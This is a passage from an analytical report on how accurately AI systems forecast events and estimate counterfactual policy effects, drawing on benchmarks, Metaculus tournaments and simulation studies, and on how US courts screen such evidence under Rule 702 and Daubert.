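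Comparing leaderboards from different months can also mislead readers. In March 2026 the institute began reporting a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the adjusted Brier score). Always answering 50 percent gives 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Dominus found that the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. The index fell because the average difficulty that the institute adds back rose as harder questions entered the pool. An official who compared Cassi's August score of 76.6 with the superforecasters' April score would wrongly conclude that the AI was still well behind.

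### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared improving machines with a two-year-old snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and experiments from the original research found that teams beat individuals. The company's earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, says that about eight people answered each question under severe time pressure, compared with at least 16 on a basic paid project.

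The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute concedes much of the point about the old baseline. It cautions that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time. Human forecasters have probably also improved since 2024, if only because they can now use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on the long-superseded GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24 to 28 percent.

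Good Judgment also objects to the questions. It argues that dataset questions suit a machine because they reward looking up figures and calculating how often something has happened before. The company says some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, while its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. The institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which is why it emphasized Cassi's lead on the market questions.

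The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results by early December. A new round would make the extrapolation unnecessary, but Good Judgment expects the other problems to remain unless the forecasters can work in teams and update their forecasts.

### How much comes from the market price

GPT-4.5 scored high in 2025 because it closely followed prediction markets, which are accurate. Bastani and colleagues reported that its market forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the crowd probabilities in its prompt, and that it repeated the crowd's probability exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The superforecasters could also see the crowd's probability, and one wrote that a price of 36 percent seemed about right.

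Dominus therefore tested whether forecasters added anything to the market. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did reliably worse than the market price and none did reliably better. These counts include a correction for running 527 tests, some of which would look impressive by chance. Without the correction, two entries count as reliably better than the market. Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 Brier points and the superforecaster median by 0.017. Luck alone would produce about two such results among the entries that could plausibly have been level with the market.

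Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be considered separately because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute had singled out Cassi's system for a high score on the same leaderboard.

The article describes the market price as the one forecasters were shown, but the 527 tests use the price on the due date, which is about ten days newer, somewhat more accurate, and therefore harder to beat. Even so, about three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored no better than if they had copied the older price from the prompt.

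The most useful results for an institution are probably from the institute's own plain models, which it ran with and without the crowd's probability. Their typical Brier Index was 51.5 without that probability, barely better than answering 50 percent every time, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the crowd's probability would have scored 70.9. A judge asking what a merger would do to adhesive prices has no such crowd forecast to supply. Systems with search tools do much better than these plain models, and their results on dataset questions show that they can manage without a crowd forecast where data are plentiful.

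Good Judgment cites a related *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system matched the market and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on market-based trackers. The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' answers from the bots. It chose ten bots to form a team based on their results on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the choice. Each team's forecast was usually the median of its members' forecasts.

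A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. For scale, Metaculus puts the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 at about 16 points on a closely related measure.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
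| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, contains the latest available results. The professionals' lead over AI was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Good Judgment said in July that professionals had won every Metaculus round "by a large margin", which was true of the 2024 and 2025 seasons but not of summer 2026.

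The range in the spring analysis is more informative than the p-value. The true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 4.87 points in the professionals' favour to 2.37 points in the bots' favour. Metaculus warns against calling this a tie. But the range excludes a gap close to the 20 points of a year earlier, so an institution choosing between a professional panel and a team of the best bots could reasonably decide on cost or speed.

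An institution would more likely use one system than ten, and single bots are a little weaker than ten together. In spring the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team. In summer four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. Some of that ranking is luck, because the leaders' scores are close. Neither comparison fully addresses Good Judgment's point about teamwork, because Metaculus combined the professionals' separate forecasts arithmetically.

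Open tournaments show similar results. de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in late August. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with an AI forecasting company. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. The Metaculus team results are stronger evidence that they equal top humans than that they beat them.

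### What is inside a forecasting system

None of the leading entries is a language model answering a question by itself. Cassi's system, as its makers described it to the institute, first writes sub-questions and turns them into search queries. For the bird flu question, the sub-questions might be how many cases there had been so far and how fast the virus was spreading. The system then retrieves recent pages and discards those that are old or irrelevant. Several models each make a forecast from the remaining pages, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final number.

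For questions from prediction platforms, the version described in January had one more stage, in which a language model reviewed any final forecast that differed sharply from the market price and could change it. This improved the score by nearly 0.01 Brier points, more than half of the 0.017 gap that then separated the best systems from the superforecasters. The stage requires a market price, so it cannot help with questions that no market covers.

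xAI's entry from the same period was much simpler. The model got the question, search tools and a place to run code, made eight forecasts, and averaged them. The two systems tied, so a long pipeline is evidently not the only way to do well. Still, *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good software around a model was worth about nine months of progress in the models themselves.

Search seems to matter most. According to the same review, a system called AIA Forecaster had a Brier score 3.6 times as high without search in a live test. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes two other features of the system, which the investment firm Bridgewater built. A supervising model reconciles disagreements between several forecasting agents, and a statistical correction then counters the tendency of language models to give probabilities too close to 50 percent. For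 example, if events that a system puts at 70 percent have happened 80 percent of the time, the correction raises new forecasts of 70 percent. Cassi leaves out this correction because it finds that current models are already well calibrated.

Combining forecasts helps only if the forecasts are good. In the summer season, the team of ten top bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. An agency that takes the median answer from every AI product it can find may do worse than one that chooses a few with good records.

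The surrounding software can also fail in ways that have little to do with judgement. One bot maker lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error. Others found that their bots treated open questions as already settled and gave near-certain answers. An accuracy record therefore applies to a particular combination of models, search sources, instructions and corrections. If a supplier replaces the model or loses access to a news archive, the old record becomes weaker evidence, even if the product keeps its name. An institution should ask which version earned the score and whether that version could consult a market price.

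### The questions behind the record

ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but Good Judgment noted in April that the resolved ones are mostly short-range. Many were also nearly settled when forecasters saw them. Dominus found that half of the market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent. Metaculus adds questions with numerical answers, but its spring questions all resolved within about five months. A regulator deciding on a twenty-year rule therefore has very little evidence from either source about how accurate forecasts are at that range.

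The track record may also be a poor guide where the world is changing in ways that past data don't reflect. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, but AI solved one in September.

Every scored question is about what actually happens, and Alexander says it remains to be proved that AI does as well on "what if" questions. A forecasting system could have been scored on its prediction of whether the court would block Henkel's purchase of Liquid Nails, but not on its estimate of what the merger would have cost consumers.

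## How accurate AI is on what-if questions

Researchers have tested AI on what-if questions in artificial worlds, on past policies whose effects economists have estimated, and on experiments with people. In most of these tests up to December 2026, the better models usually got the direction of an effect right but were much less reliable about its size. None of the tests closely resembles the adhesives merger, and few used the newest models at their full capability.

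### Worlds that researchers can replay

The most thorough test so far is the November 2026 version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, from the Forecasting Research Institute. It uses three simulators: Micropolis, an open-source release of the original SimCity; the strategy game FreeCiv, with five computer-controlled civilisations; and Starsim, which simulates a disease spreading among 5,000 people.

The researchers run a world to a certain point and write a report on its state and history. A language model reads the report and answers questions about what happens next. The researchers then replay the world 1,000 times from the same point, with different random numbers each time. If an event happens in 300 replays, its true probability is about 30 percent.

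Real forecasting questions never reveal this number. If an event has true probability q and a forecaster says f, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is luck, which no forecaster can remove, so the benchmark subtracts it. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance to an event with a true probability of 30 percent would get an ordinary Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happened. Luck accounts for 0.21 of that, and the forecaster's own error accounts for the other 0.04.

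The researchers tested 24 models and set the 20 that allowed it to their lowest level of reasoning. Most questions came in batches of up to 50 per prompt. The results therefore probably understate what the best systems can do with time to reason and tools for running code. Some of the error was also unavoidable, because the models were given only the written report, while the replays started from the full saved game. The benchmark lacks a proper human comparison. In a pilot for the June version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, ten people answered 24 questions, and their combined forecast did about as well as spreading the probability evenly over the possible ranges.

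### Rare events and large numbers

For the main test of rare events, the researchers let 15 Micropolis cities run without a mayor and asked each model about the next three to ten game years. Each model answered 940 questions about events that happened in at least one replay but in no more than 5 percent of them. The true probability averaged 1.5 percent, and every model overestimated it, with average forecasts from 5 to 30 percent. If such an event would cost $1 billion, the true expected loss is $15 million, but an agency relying on these models would estimate $50 million to $300 million.

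Any imperfect forecaster will tend to overestimate rare events, because a forecast for a 1.5 percent event has far more room to be too high than too low. Answering 5 percent every time would have beaten all 24 models, but only someone who already knew the events were rare would do that. A fairer baseline is the rate at which the same event happened in the other cities, and 16 of the 24 models beat it. More capable models overestimated less.

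The models made the opposite mistake when asked for a range for a quantity, such as how many cities a civilisation would capture. A forecaster who gives a 75th percentile expects the outcome to exceed it about a quarter of the time. In FreeCiv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56 percent of the time on average. With real data on US measles outbreaks between 1928 and 1962, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82 percent of the time, and all 28 models tested set their 75th percentiles too low.

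The measles result shows that at least one failure from the simulated worlds also appears in real epidemics. It also means that an official can't fix AI risk estimates by making them all more or less alarming, because the models gave too much probability to rare events, but the upper ends of their ranges were too low when a quantity could grow quickly.

### Updating on a revealed fact

In another FreeCiv test, the researchers asked for a forecast, revealed one true fact about the next 30 turns, and asked again. The fact might be that a civilisation had lost three cities or that two civilisations had gone to war. The researchers found the correct answer by counting how often the forecast event happened in the replays where the fact was true.

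Where the fact made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time. But they often got the size of the change wrong, and the revised forecasts were on average no more accurate than the originals. Only 7 of the 24 models improved overall. The models did worst when the fact concerned the quantity being forecast, such as a loss of cities when the question was about the number of cities.

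The starting forecasts were an even bigger problem. After the update, the models' average error score was 0.119. Someone who knew the true probability before the fact came out, and then ignored the fact, would have scored 0.015. No model beat a forecast based on how often similar events happened in the other games.

These questions call for conditional forecasts, so they don't test whether a model can isolate the effect of an action. For example, a civilisation that loses three cities was probably weak already, so a model could correctly forecast its decline without estimating how much the losses contributed.

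### A vaccination campaign

The Starsim questions do involve an action. The report described an epidemic on day 20, and the models forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 or 60. The researchers then added a sentence saying that on day 21 a vaccine would reach 25, 50 or 90 percent of the population and cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95 percent. They used four epidemics that differed only in how easily the disease spread.

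Among the 23 models that answered every question, more capable models tended to be more accurate. The correlation between general capability and accuracy was 0.67 (plausible range 0.34 to 0.85). All 23 did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Capability mattered most at 25 percent vaccine coverage and least at 90 percent, perhaps because a vaccine that reaches almost everyone stops the epidemic, which makes the answer easy. Beyond unavoidable randomness, the typical error was equivalent to about 153 people by day 40 and 191 by day 60.

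For the same epidemics without a vaccine, the researchers compared the models with the standard susceptible-infected-recovered equations. The central one is

new infections per day = β × S × I ÷ N

where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I is the number who are infectious, N is the population, and β reflects how easily the disease spreads. For example, with β at 0.3, 4,000 susceptible people and 500 infectious people in a population of 5,000, there would be 120 new infections that day. Only 7 of the 24 models beat these equations, although the report contained everything needed to work them out.

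An AI agent that can run code could solve such equations in seconds. A health agency should therefore probably ask for the standard model, its output and any reasons for departing from that model, instead of asking a language model for a number.

The vaccination scores measure only how well a model forecasts infections when the vaccine is used. They don't measure how well it estimates the number of infections the vaccine prevents, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

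### Forty policies with published answers

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on questions about real policies, including minimum wages, class sizes and gun laws. The benchmark has 40 cases from published research in economics and social science. Each model answered every case ten times with each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials.

He classified 21 of the cases as counter-intuitive, meaning that the published finding contradicts what an informed layperson would expect. In one well-known study, Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. The researchers argued that parents came to see the fine as a price for a service.

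GPT-5.2 answered 96.3 percent of all trials correctly, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 79.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 at 74.7 percent and GPT-4.1 at 67.6 percent. Three human annotators, one of them an economist, scored between 63 and 65 percent without looking anything up. Newer models have since replaced these four AI models.

These totals overstate the models' ability. Fourteen of the cases were yes-or-no questions, on which the models scored 98.7 percent, but the correct answer to all fourteen was "no". In the other 26 cases, the task was to determine whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without the policy. Accuracy on those cases was 69.3 percent overall, but GPT-4.1 scored only 51.7 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 94.3 percent.

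The prompt made about as much difference as the model:

| Prompt | All 40 cases | 26 direction questions | Counter-intuitive direction questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| List causes and confounding factors in a set format | 96.1% | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Think step by step | 95.5% | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| Plain question | 80.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 68.6% | 53.3% | 64.7% |
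| Some analysts think the policy had no effect | 57.1% | 34.2% | 41.6% |

On the direction questions, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points for obvious findings but only 13.8 points for counter-intuitive ones. He concludes that the models start with an intuitive answer and that reasoning only partly overcomes it.

The wording of the questions may explain some of the errors. The direction questions asked what would have happened if the policy had not existed, so a model that correctly recalls that fines increased lateness must reverse this and answer "decrease". When the correct answer was "increase", 72 percent of the wrong answers were "decrease", the answer a model would give if it failed to reverse the effect. Overall accuracy was almost the same on obvious and counter-intuitive direction questions, at 68 and 69 percent, which would be surprising if intuition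 were the main cause of error. But the wording doesn't explain why reasoning helped less with counter-intuitive findings, so He's explanation may still be partly right.

The last prompt in the table is the most worrying for courts. He calls it a fictitious consensus, but it said only that "some analysts" thought the policy had no meaningful effect and asked whether the model agreed. It cut accuracy on the direction questions from 72 to 34 percent, about the same as guessing at random among three answers. A party in a lawsuit could easily include its own expert's opinion in the prompt, perhaps without meaning to bias the answer. The other side should be able to see the full prompt and run it again without the opinion.

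Asking again with the same prompt helps much less. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts raised overall accuracy only from 79.6 to 80.5 percent, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes.

He chose studies prominent enough that the models had probably seen them in training, so the benchmark partly tests memory. Accuracy did not detectably vary with how often a study had been cited. He takes this as evidence that the models were not simply recalling famous results, but the evidence is weak because all 40 studies were fairly well known. GPT-5.2's score shows that a model can report the established finding correctly under most prompts, but it is a much weaker guide to how accurate a model would be about a policy that nobody has studied.

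### Rule changes on a Chinese social network

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) used less familiar policies in *No Note Is an Island*. Weibo, a Chinese social network, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. The researchers looked at five changes to this feature between 2023 and 2025, including one that paid users for approved corrections. For each change, they asked whether each of four measures of activity, such as the number of submissions, would increase, decrease or stay about the same over the first two weeks and over a later two-month period. This produced 40 questions.

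GPT-6 Astra answered 66.7 percent of the questions correctly. The other three models scored between 39 and 53 percent, and 12 human forecasters averaged 50 percent. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the human forecasters is encouraging, but the 40 questions involve only five policy changes, so one unusual change could shift the result considerably.

The answer key consists of counterfactual estimates, which Fan and colleagues made by fitting a statistical model to activity before each policy change and extending the trend. This method counts the effects of anything else that happened on Weibo at the same time as part of the policy's apparent effect. The researchers say they do not claim that the policies caused the changes in activity.

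The researchers also tried to predict daily activity on the platform. Language models proposed settings for a simulation of its users, which the researchers tuned on the first 10 or 30 days after each change and then ran without further tuning. Its forecasts for the following weeks had almost no relationship with the actual ups and downs, with average correlations ranging from −0.10 to 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. A platform could perhaps use GPT-6 Astra to guess whether payments would bring in more corrections, but it couldn't use the simulation to decide how many reviewers to schedule on a given day.

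### Scoring the explanation instead of the answer

Some what-if questions are so broad that no one can write an answer key. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 of them from websites about science, alternative history and imaginary worlds. One example is what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. The paper's benchmark, WhatIfBench, scores the quality of the explanation in each answer.

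Another language model, GPT-5.4, breaks each answer into a diagram of claims joined by cause-and-effect links and checks what share of the links the text supports. It also marks the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and stating uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two marks. GPT-5.5 came first of six models with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. The automatic scores correlated at 0.83 with human scores, compared with 0.94 between human scorers.

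The most common fault in weak answers was a missing step between a cause and its supposed effect. It appeared in about half of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 60 to 70 percent of the other models'. Between 30 and 39 percent of the other models' weak answers also drifted from the premise, compared with 14.5 percent of GPT-5.5's. A merger analysis with this fault might assume that Loctite and Liquid Nails have one owner and later count on them to undercut each other. A judge can look for such faults without knowing any economics.

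Wang and colleagues say their method measures whether an explanation is coherent and well supported by its own text. But a high score wouldn't show that the answer is true, because an explanation can meet both standards and still start from a false belief about how people behave.

Yang's loan study, which used GPT-3.5, relied on a similar check. It first tested predictions of what loans had actually earned. The best prompt had GPT-3.5 imitate a discussion among four experts and gave it a forecast from a conventional machine-learning model. With that prompt, GPT-3.5's predictions explained 2.84 percent of the variation in returns, while the best conventional model alone explained 3.48 percent. Without the machine-learning forecast, GPT-3.5 never exceeded 1.97 percent. None of these methods could predict much about an individual loan.

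Yang then asked what each loan would have earned at a different interest rate. No one knows the true answers, so Yang checked the model's answers against two rules. A borrower who defaulted should still default at a higher rate, and one who repaid should still repay at a lower rate. The model's answers followed the first rule 85.3 percent of the time and the second 99.6 percent. Answers from the newer GPT-4o followed both rules every time on a sample of 10,000 loans.

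The rules can catch a nonsensical answer, but they are easy to satisfy. A model that predicted the same outcome for every loan as actually occurred would satisfy them perfectly, even though this would mean that interest rates never affect default. GPT-3.5 estimated that 9.65 percent of loans would default under the alternative rates, and a conventional statistical method estimated 6.22 percent. Yang prefers GPT-3.5's estimate partly because it is closer to the 12.34 percent that defaulted under the original rates. That seems reasonable for a small change in rates, but being closer to the original figure can't show which estimate is right.

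### Simulated populations

Researchers can also ask a language model to answer as many different people, then combine the answers. Each person is described in a profile, usually based on a real survey respondent, that includes their age, politics and earlier answers. The researchers give the model one profile at a time, along with a scenario, and it responds as that person might. To estimate the effect of a message or policy, they give different versions of the scenario to different simulated people and compare the average responses. Some studies also let the simulated people talk to each other before they decide.

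*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) describes a carefully designed model of consumer confidence. Each simulated person has a profile drawn from survey respondents and receives only information dated before the forecast. The researchers combine the answers using the survey's population weights and compare the results with official figures.

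Much of the enthusiasm for these simulations goes back to studies from 2024. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes how Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations reproduced people's answers to a large US social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80 percent of their answers, the simulation would match 68 percent of them.

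Predicting how people respond to a change is close to answering a what-if question. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4 on one large experiment about emotions and gender, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

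*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. It also did well on studies that were not public when its training data ended, so memory is an unlikely explanation for its accuracy. Its predictions for 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, were less accurate but still comparable to experts' combined forecasts.

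The main problem was that GPT-4 overestimated effects. Its predictions were about twice as large as the real effects, according to Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology. A high correlation doesn't rule this out. If the true effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1. The model would correctly identify the best message but overstate its benefit twofold in any comparison with its cost. If the exaggeration is consistent, an agency can halve the predictions, but it needs similar experiments with known results to check that consistency. Bickley also notes that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

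### Later replications and failures

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested an AI system on experiments on behaviour in real settings, which are closer to policy than survey questions are. The system correctly predicted 78 percent of the outcomes of 276 economics experiments. It did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

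*The AI interviewer* describes a study in which Cui and colleagues reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the human participants. The simulation reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where an effect depends on some other factor. Regulators often need the interactions most. For example, if a price rise hurts low-income households more than others, a simulation might get the average harm about right but miss the difference between households.

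In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated people also behave realistically in groups. They repeated three foreign-policy experiments in which people had decided alone, discussed the question as equals, or advised a leader. One experiment described the same response to an epidemic in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. They gave GPT-4o the original participants' profiles and had the simulated people hold the same discussions.

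The simulation matched the human findings in all three individual experiments. In groups, its effects had the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons, but sometimes differed greatly in size. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people. They also mention an experiment on a reasoning task in which simulated groups reached agreement sooner than human groups. An institution that uses simulated stakeholders to find objections to a rule may therefore miss some.

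Better training may correct some of these errors. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 past experiments. On studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the spread of human answers 26 percent better than the original model's and 13 percent better than GPT-4o's. Most published tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so current models may well do better. However, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states in its title why realistic answers are not enough. A simulated public could match every result of an opinion poll and still respond wrongly when a policy changes.

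### From average responses to a new policy

An accurate prediction of how people respond on average can support a claim about a new policy, but only for the part of the policy's effect that consists of such responses. The adhesives merger shows how much this leaves out. Suppose an analyst uses simulated shoppers to work out whether the merged firm would raise prices. A tube sells for $10 and costs $6 to supply, so the firm makes $400 on every 100 tubes. It considers charging $10.50. (All these figures are invented.)

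| | Buyers lost to other firms | Tubes sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price stays at $10 | 0 | 100 | $400 |
| Price rises, real shoppers | 10 | 90 | $405 |
| Price rises, simulated shoppers | 20 | 80 | $360 |

The simulation correctly shows that some buyers leave, but it doubles the number, an error as large as GPT-4's in the survey experiments. Because the simulated shoppers are too sensitive to price, a profitable price rise looks unprofitable, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the merger is harmless.

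Even a perfect simulation of shoppers would cover only one side of the market. The effect of the merger also depends on how rival firms set their prices, whether new brands appear and what stores decide to stock. An analyst could simulate these decisions too, but survey experiments don't test whether the simulated managers behave like real ones. People also don't always do what they say in surveys, and they may change their behaviour once they get used to a policy, as Lucas warned. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) discusses the claim that AI can predict human behaviour "in any experiment expressible in language", which has drawn criticism. Even if that claim were true, it would not cover a merger, which is not an experiment of this type.

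An agency can reduce the errors in simulated responses by collecting some human data. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls replacing human subjects with simulated ones unreliable and mainly studies ways to use the two together. One such method, called prediction-powered inference, corrects a large simulation with a small human sample:

estimated effect = simulated effect in the large sample + (human effect − simulated effect) in the small sample

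Suppose a simulation of 10,000 people predicts that a new warning label will persuade 8 percent of them to stop buying a product. The agency then tests the label on 400 real people and finds that it persuades 4 percent, while a simulation of those same people predicted 7 percent. The simulation overestimated the effect by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8 − 3, or 5 percent. The simulation helps only if its errors are fairly consistent. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated responses sometimes improved an estimate from an unrepresentative human sample. The correction also applies only to what the human test measured, so it would not show how manufacturers would respond to the label.

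### How far forecasting skill carries over

A supplier may offer a good forecasting record as evidence that its system can also answer what-if questions. *ForecastBench-Sim* gives the most direct evidence on whether one ability indicates the other. Its overall ranking of models correlated at 0.90 with Metaculus's ranking, 0.86 with that of Prophet Arena, a benchmark based on prediction-market questions, and only 0.37 with ForecastBench's.

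Most of this agreement could reflect that some models are better at nearly everything. When the researchers adjusted for general capability, the three estimates became 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and the plausible range for each included zero. The overall ranking also includes many ordinary forecasts about the simulated worlds. On the vaccination questions alone, the correlation with ForecastBench was 0.45, with a plausible range from −0.14 to 0.88. It makes sense to prefer a model with a good forecasting record, mostly because such a model is likely to be capable in general. There isn't yet good evidence of a separate forecasting skill that transfers to counterfactuals.

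Even if the ranking carried over perfectly, the level of accuracy might not. The best forecasting systems depend heavily on search, and for a merger that a court has blocked, a search would mostly find the opinions of the parties and their experts. Results reported by He suggest that such opinions can do more harm than good.

The FTC could reasonably use forecasting scores to choose between two AI systems for its next merger case. But a judge could not use those scores to determine whether an estimate of $30 million in annual harm was more likely to be twice the true figure or half of it. The judge would need results from tests in which the system estimated the effects of completed mergers without seeing the later prices.

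## How courts decide whether to admit simulation and AI evidence

Before a judge weighs an estimate like the FTC's $30 million, the other side can ask the court to exclude it. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs that decision when an expert presents the estimate, and judges have applied it to economists' what-if estimates for decades. The rule doesn't clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert to present it, and an attempt to close that gap has stalled.

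### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

The party offering an expert, called the proponent, must first show that the witness has relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. It must then show that the testimony:

- will help the judge or jury decide a disputed fact
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- applies those methods reliably to the case

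An economist in the adhesives case could satisfy the third requirement with a standard merger model and still fail the fourth, for example by using data on house paint to estimate how shoppers switch between adhesives.

The proponent must establish each point by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. The Supreme Court set that standard for admissibility in 1987, but Rule 702 didn't state it. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft changes to the rules, many courts treated the requirements as questions of weight for the jury. An amendment in December 2023 therefore wrote the standard into Rule 702. A judge who thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that an expert's data are sufficient must now exclude the testimony rather than leave the question to the jury.

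The rule does not define "reliable". Judges usually start from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court suggested five factors: whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has gone through peer review, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended judges' duty to screen scientific testimony to all expert testimony.

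The families in *Daubert* had to prove a counterfactual, that their children would probably not have had birth defects if their mothers had not taken the drug Bendectin. If 10 in every 10,000 babies have a defect without a drug and 15 in 10,000 have one with it, the drug accounts for 5 of the 15 cases, so the chance that it caused any one of them is about a third. That chance exceeds one half only if the drug more than doubles the risk. When the case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the court excluded the families' experts, partly because none of those who relied on population studies claimed that Bendectin doubled the risk. Even a correct estimate of a smaller increase would not have helped the families prove their case.

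The *Daubert* factors fit a conventional economic model fairly well but are harder to apply to a number that comes straight from a language model.

| Factor | Conventional economic model | Number taken directly from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | An opposing expert can change an assumption and recompute the result | The opponent can rerun the prompt, if the proponent discloses it and the same version is still available |
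| Peer review | Economists have published on the main methods for decades | Published tests mostly cover versions that newer ones have replaced |
| Error rate | Studies of completed mergers give a rough idea | Tests give some idea of how often the direction is right, but much less about errors in size |
| Standards | Textbooks and professional practice describe the usual checks | Nothing settled on how to word the prompt, how many times to run it or which answer to report |
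| General acceptance | Wide for standard methods | Little so far for estimating the size of an effect |

The error rate for any counterfactual has to come from similar questions with known answers. If an AI agent builds a conventional regression, the middle column applies to its method, but the opposing party also needs the agent's full log.

A judge can admit an estimate without finding it correct. Two economists who reach opposite conclusions can both satisfy Rule 702, and the court must then choose between them. Judges usually decide merger cases without a jury, and they often screen evidence less strictly in these cases because they have to read it to rule on its admissibility and can discount it later.

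### Three cases on econometric evidence

In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service said it paid them less than their white colleagues. Their regression compared people with the same job title, education and length of service, and found a gap of $331 a year in 1974. An appeals court rejected the regression because it left out other influences on pay, including differences between the counties that funded part of the salaries. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that leaving out a variable normally affects how much a regression proves, not whether a court may admit it, although some regressions are too incomplete to be relevant at all.

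An omitted variable can matter a great deal. If 60 percent of the Black employees but only 30 percent of the white employees had worked in counties that paid $1,000 less (invented figures), location would have explained $300 of the gap. But the employer had only raised this possibility, without adding the counties to the regression and showing that the gap disappeared, and the employees had evidence that they were not concentrated in the low-paying counties.

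*Bazemore* therefore gives the opponent a reason to run the better regression instead of just describing it. That seems fair when the opponent has the data, and AI agents should make running the regression cheaper. But *Bazemore* has limits. In 1999 another appeals court disregarded a regression in a discrimination case against Vassar College because it left out teaching and service, two of the criteria the college used to judge its professors.

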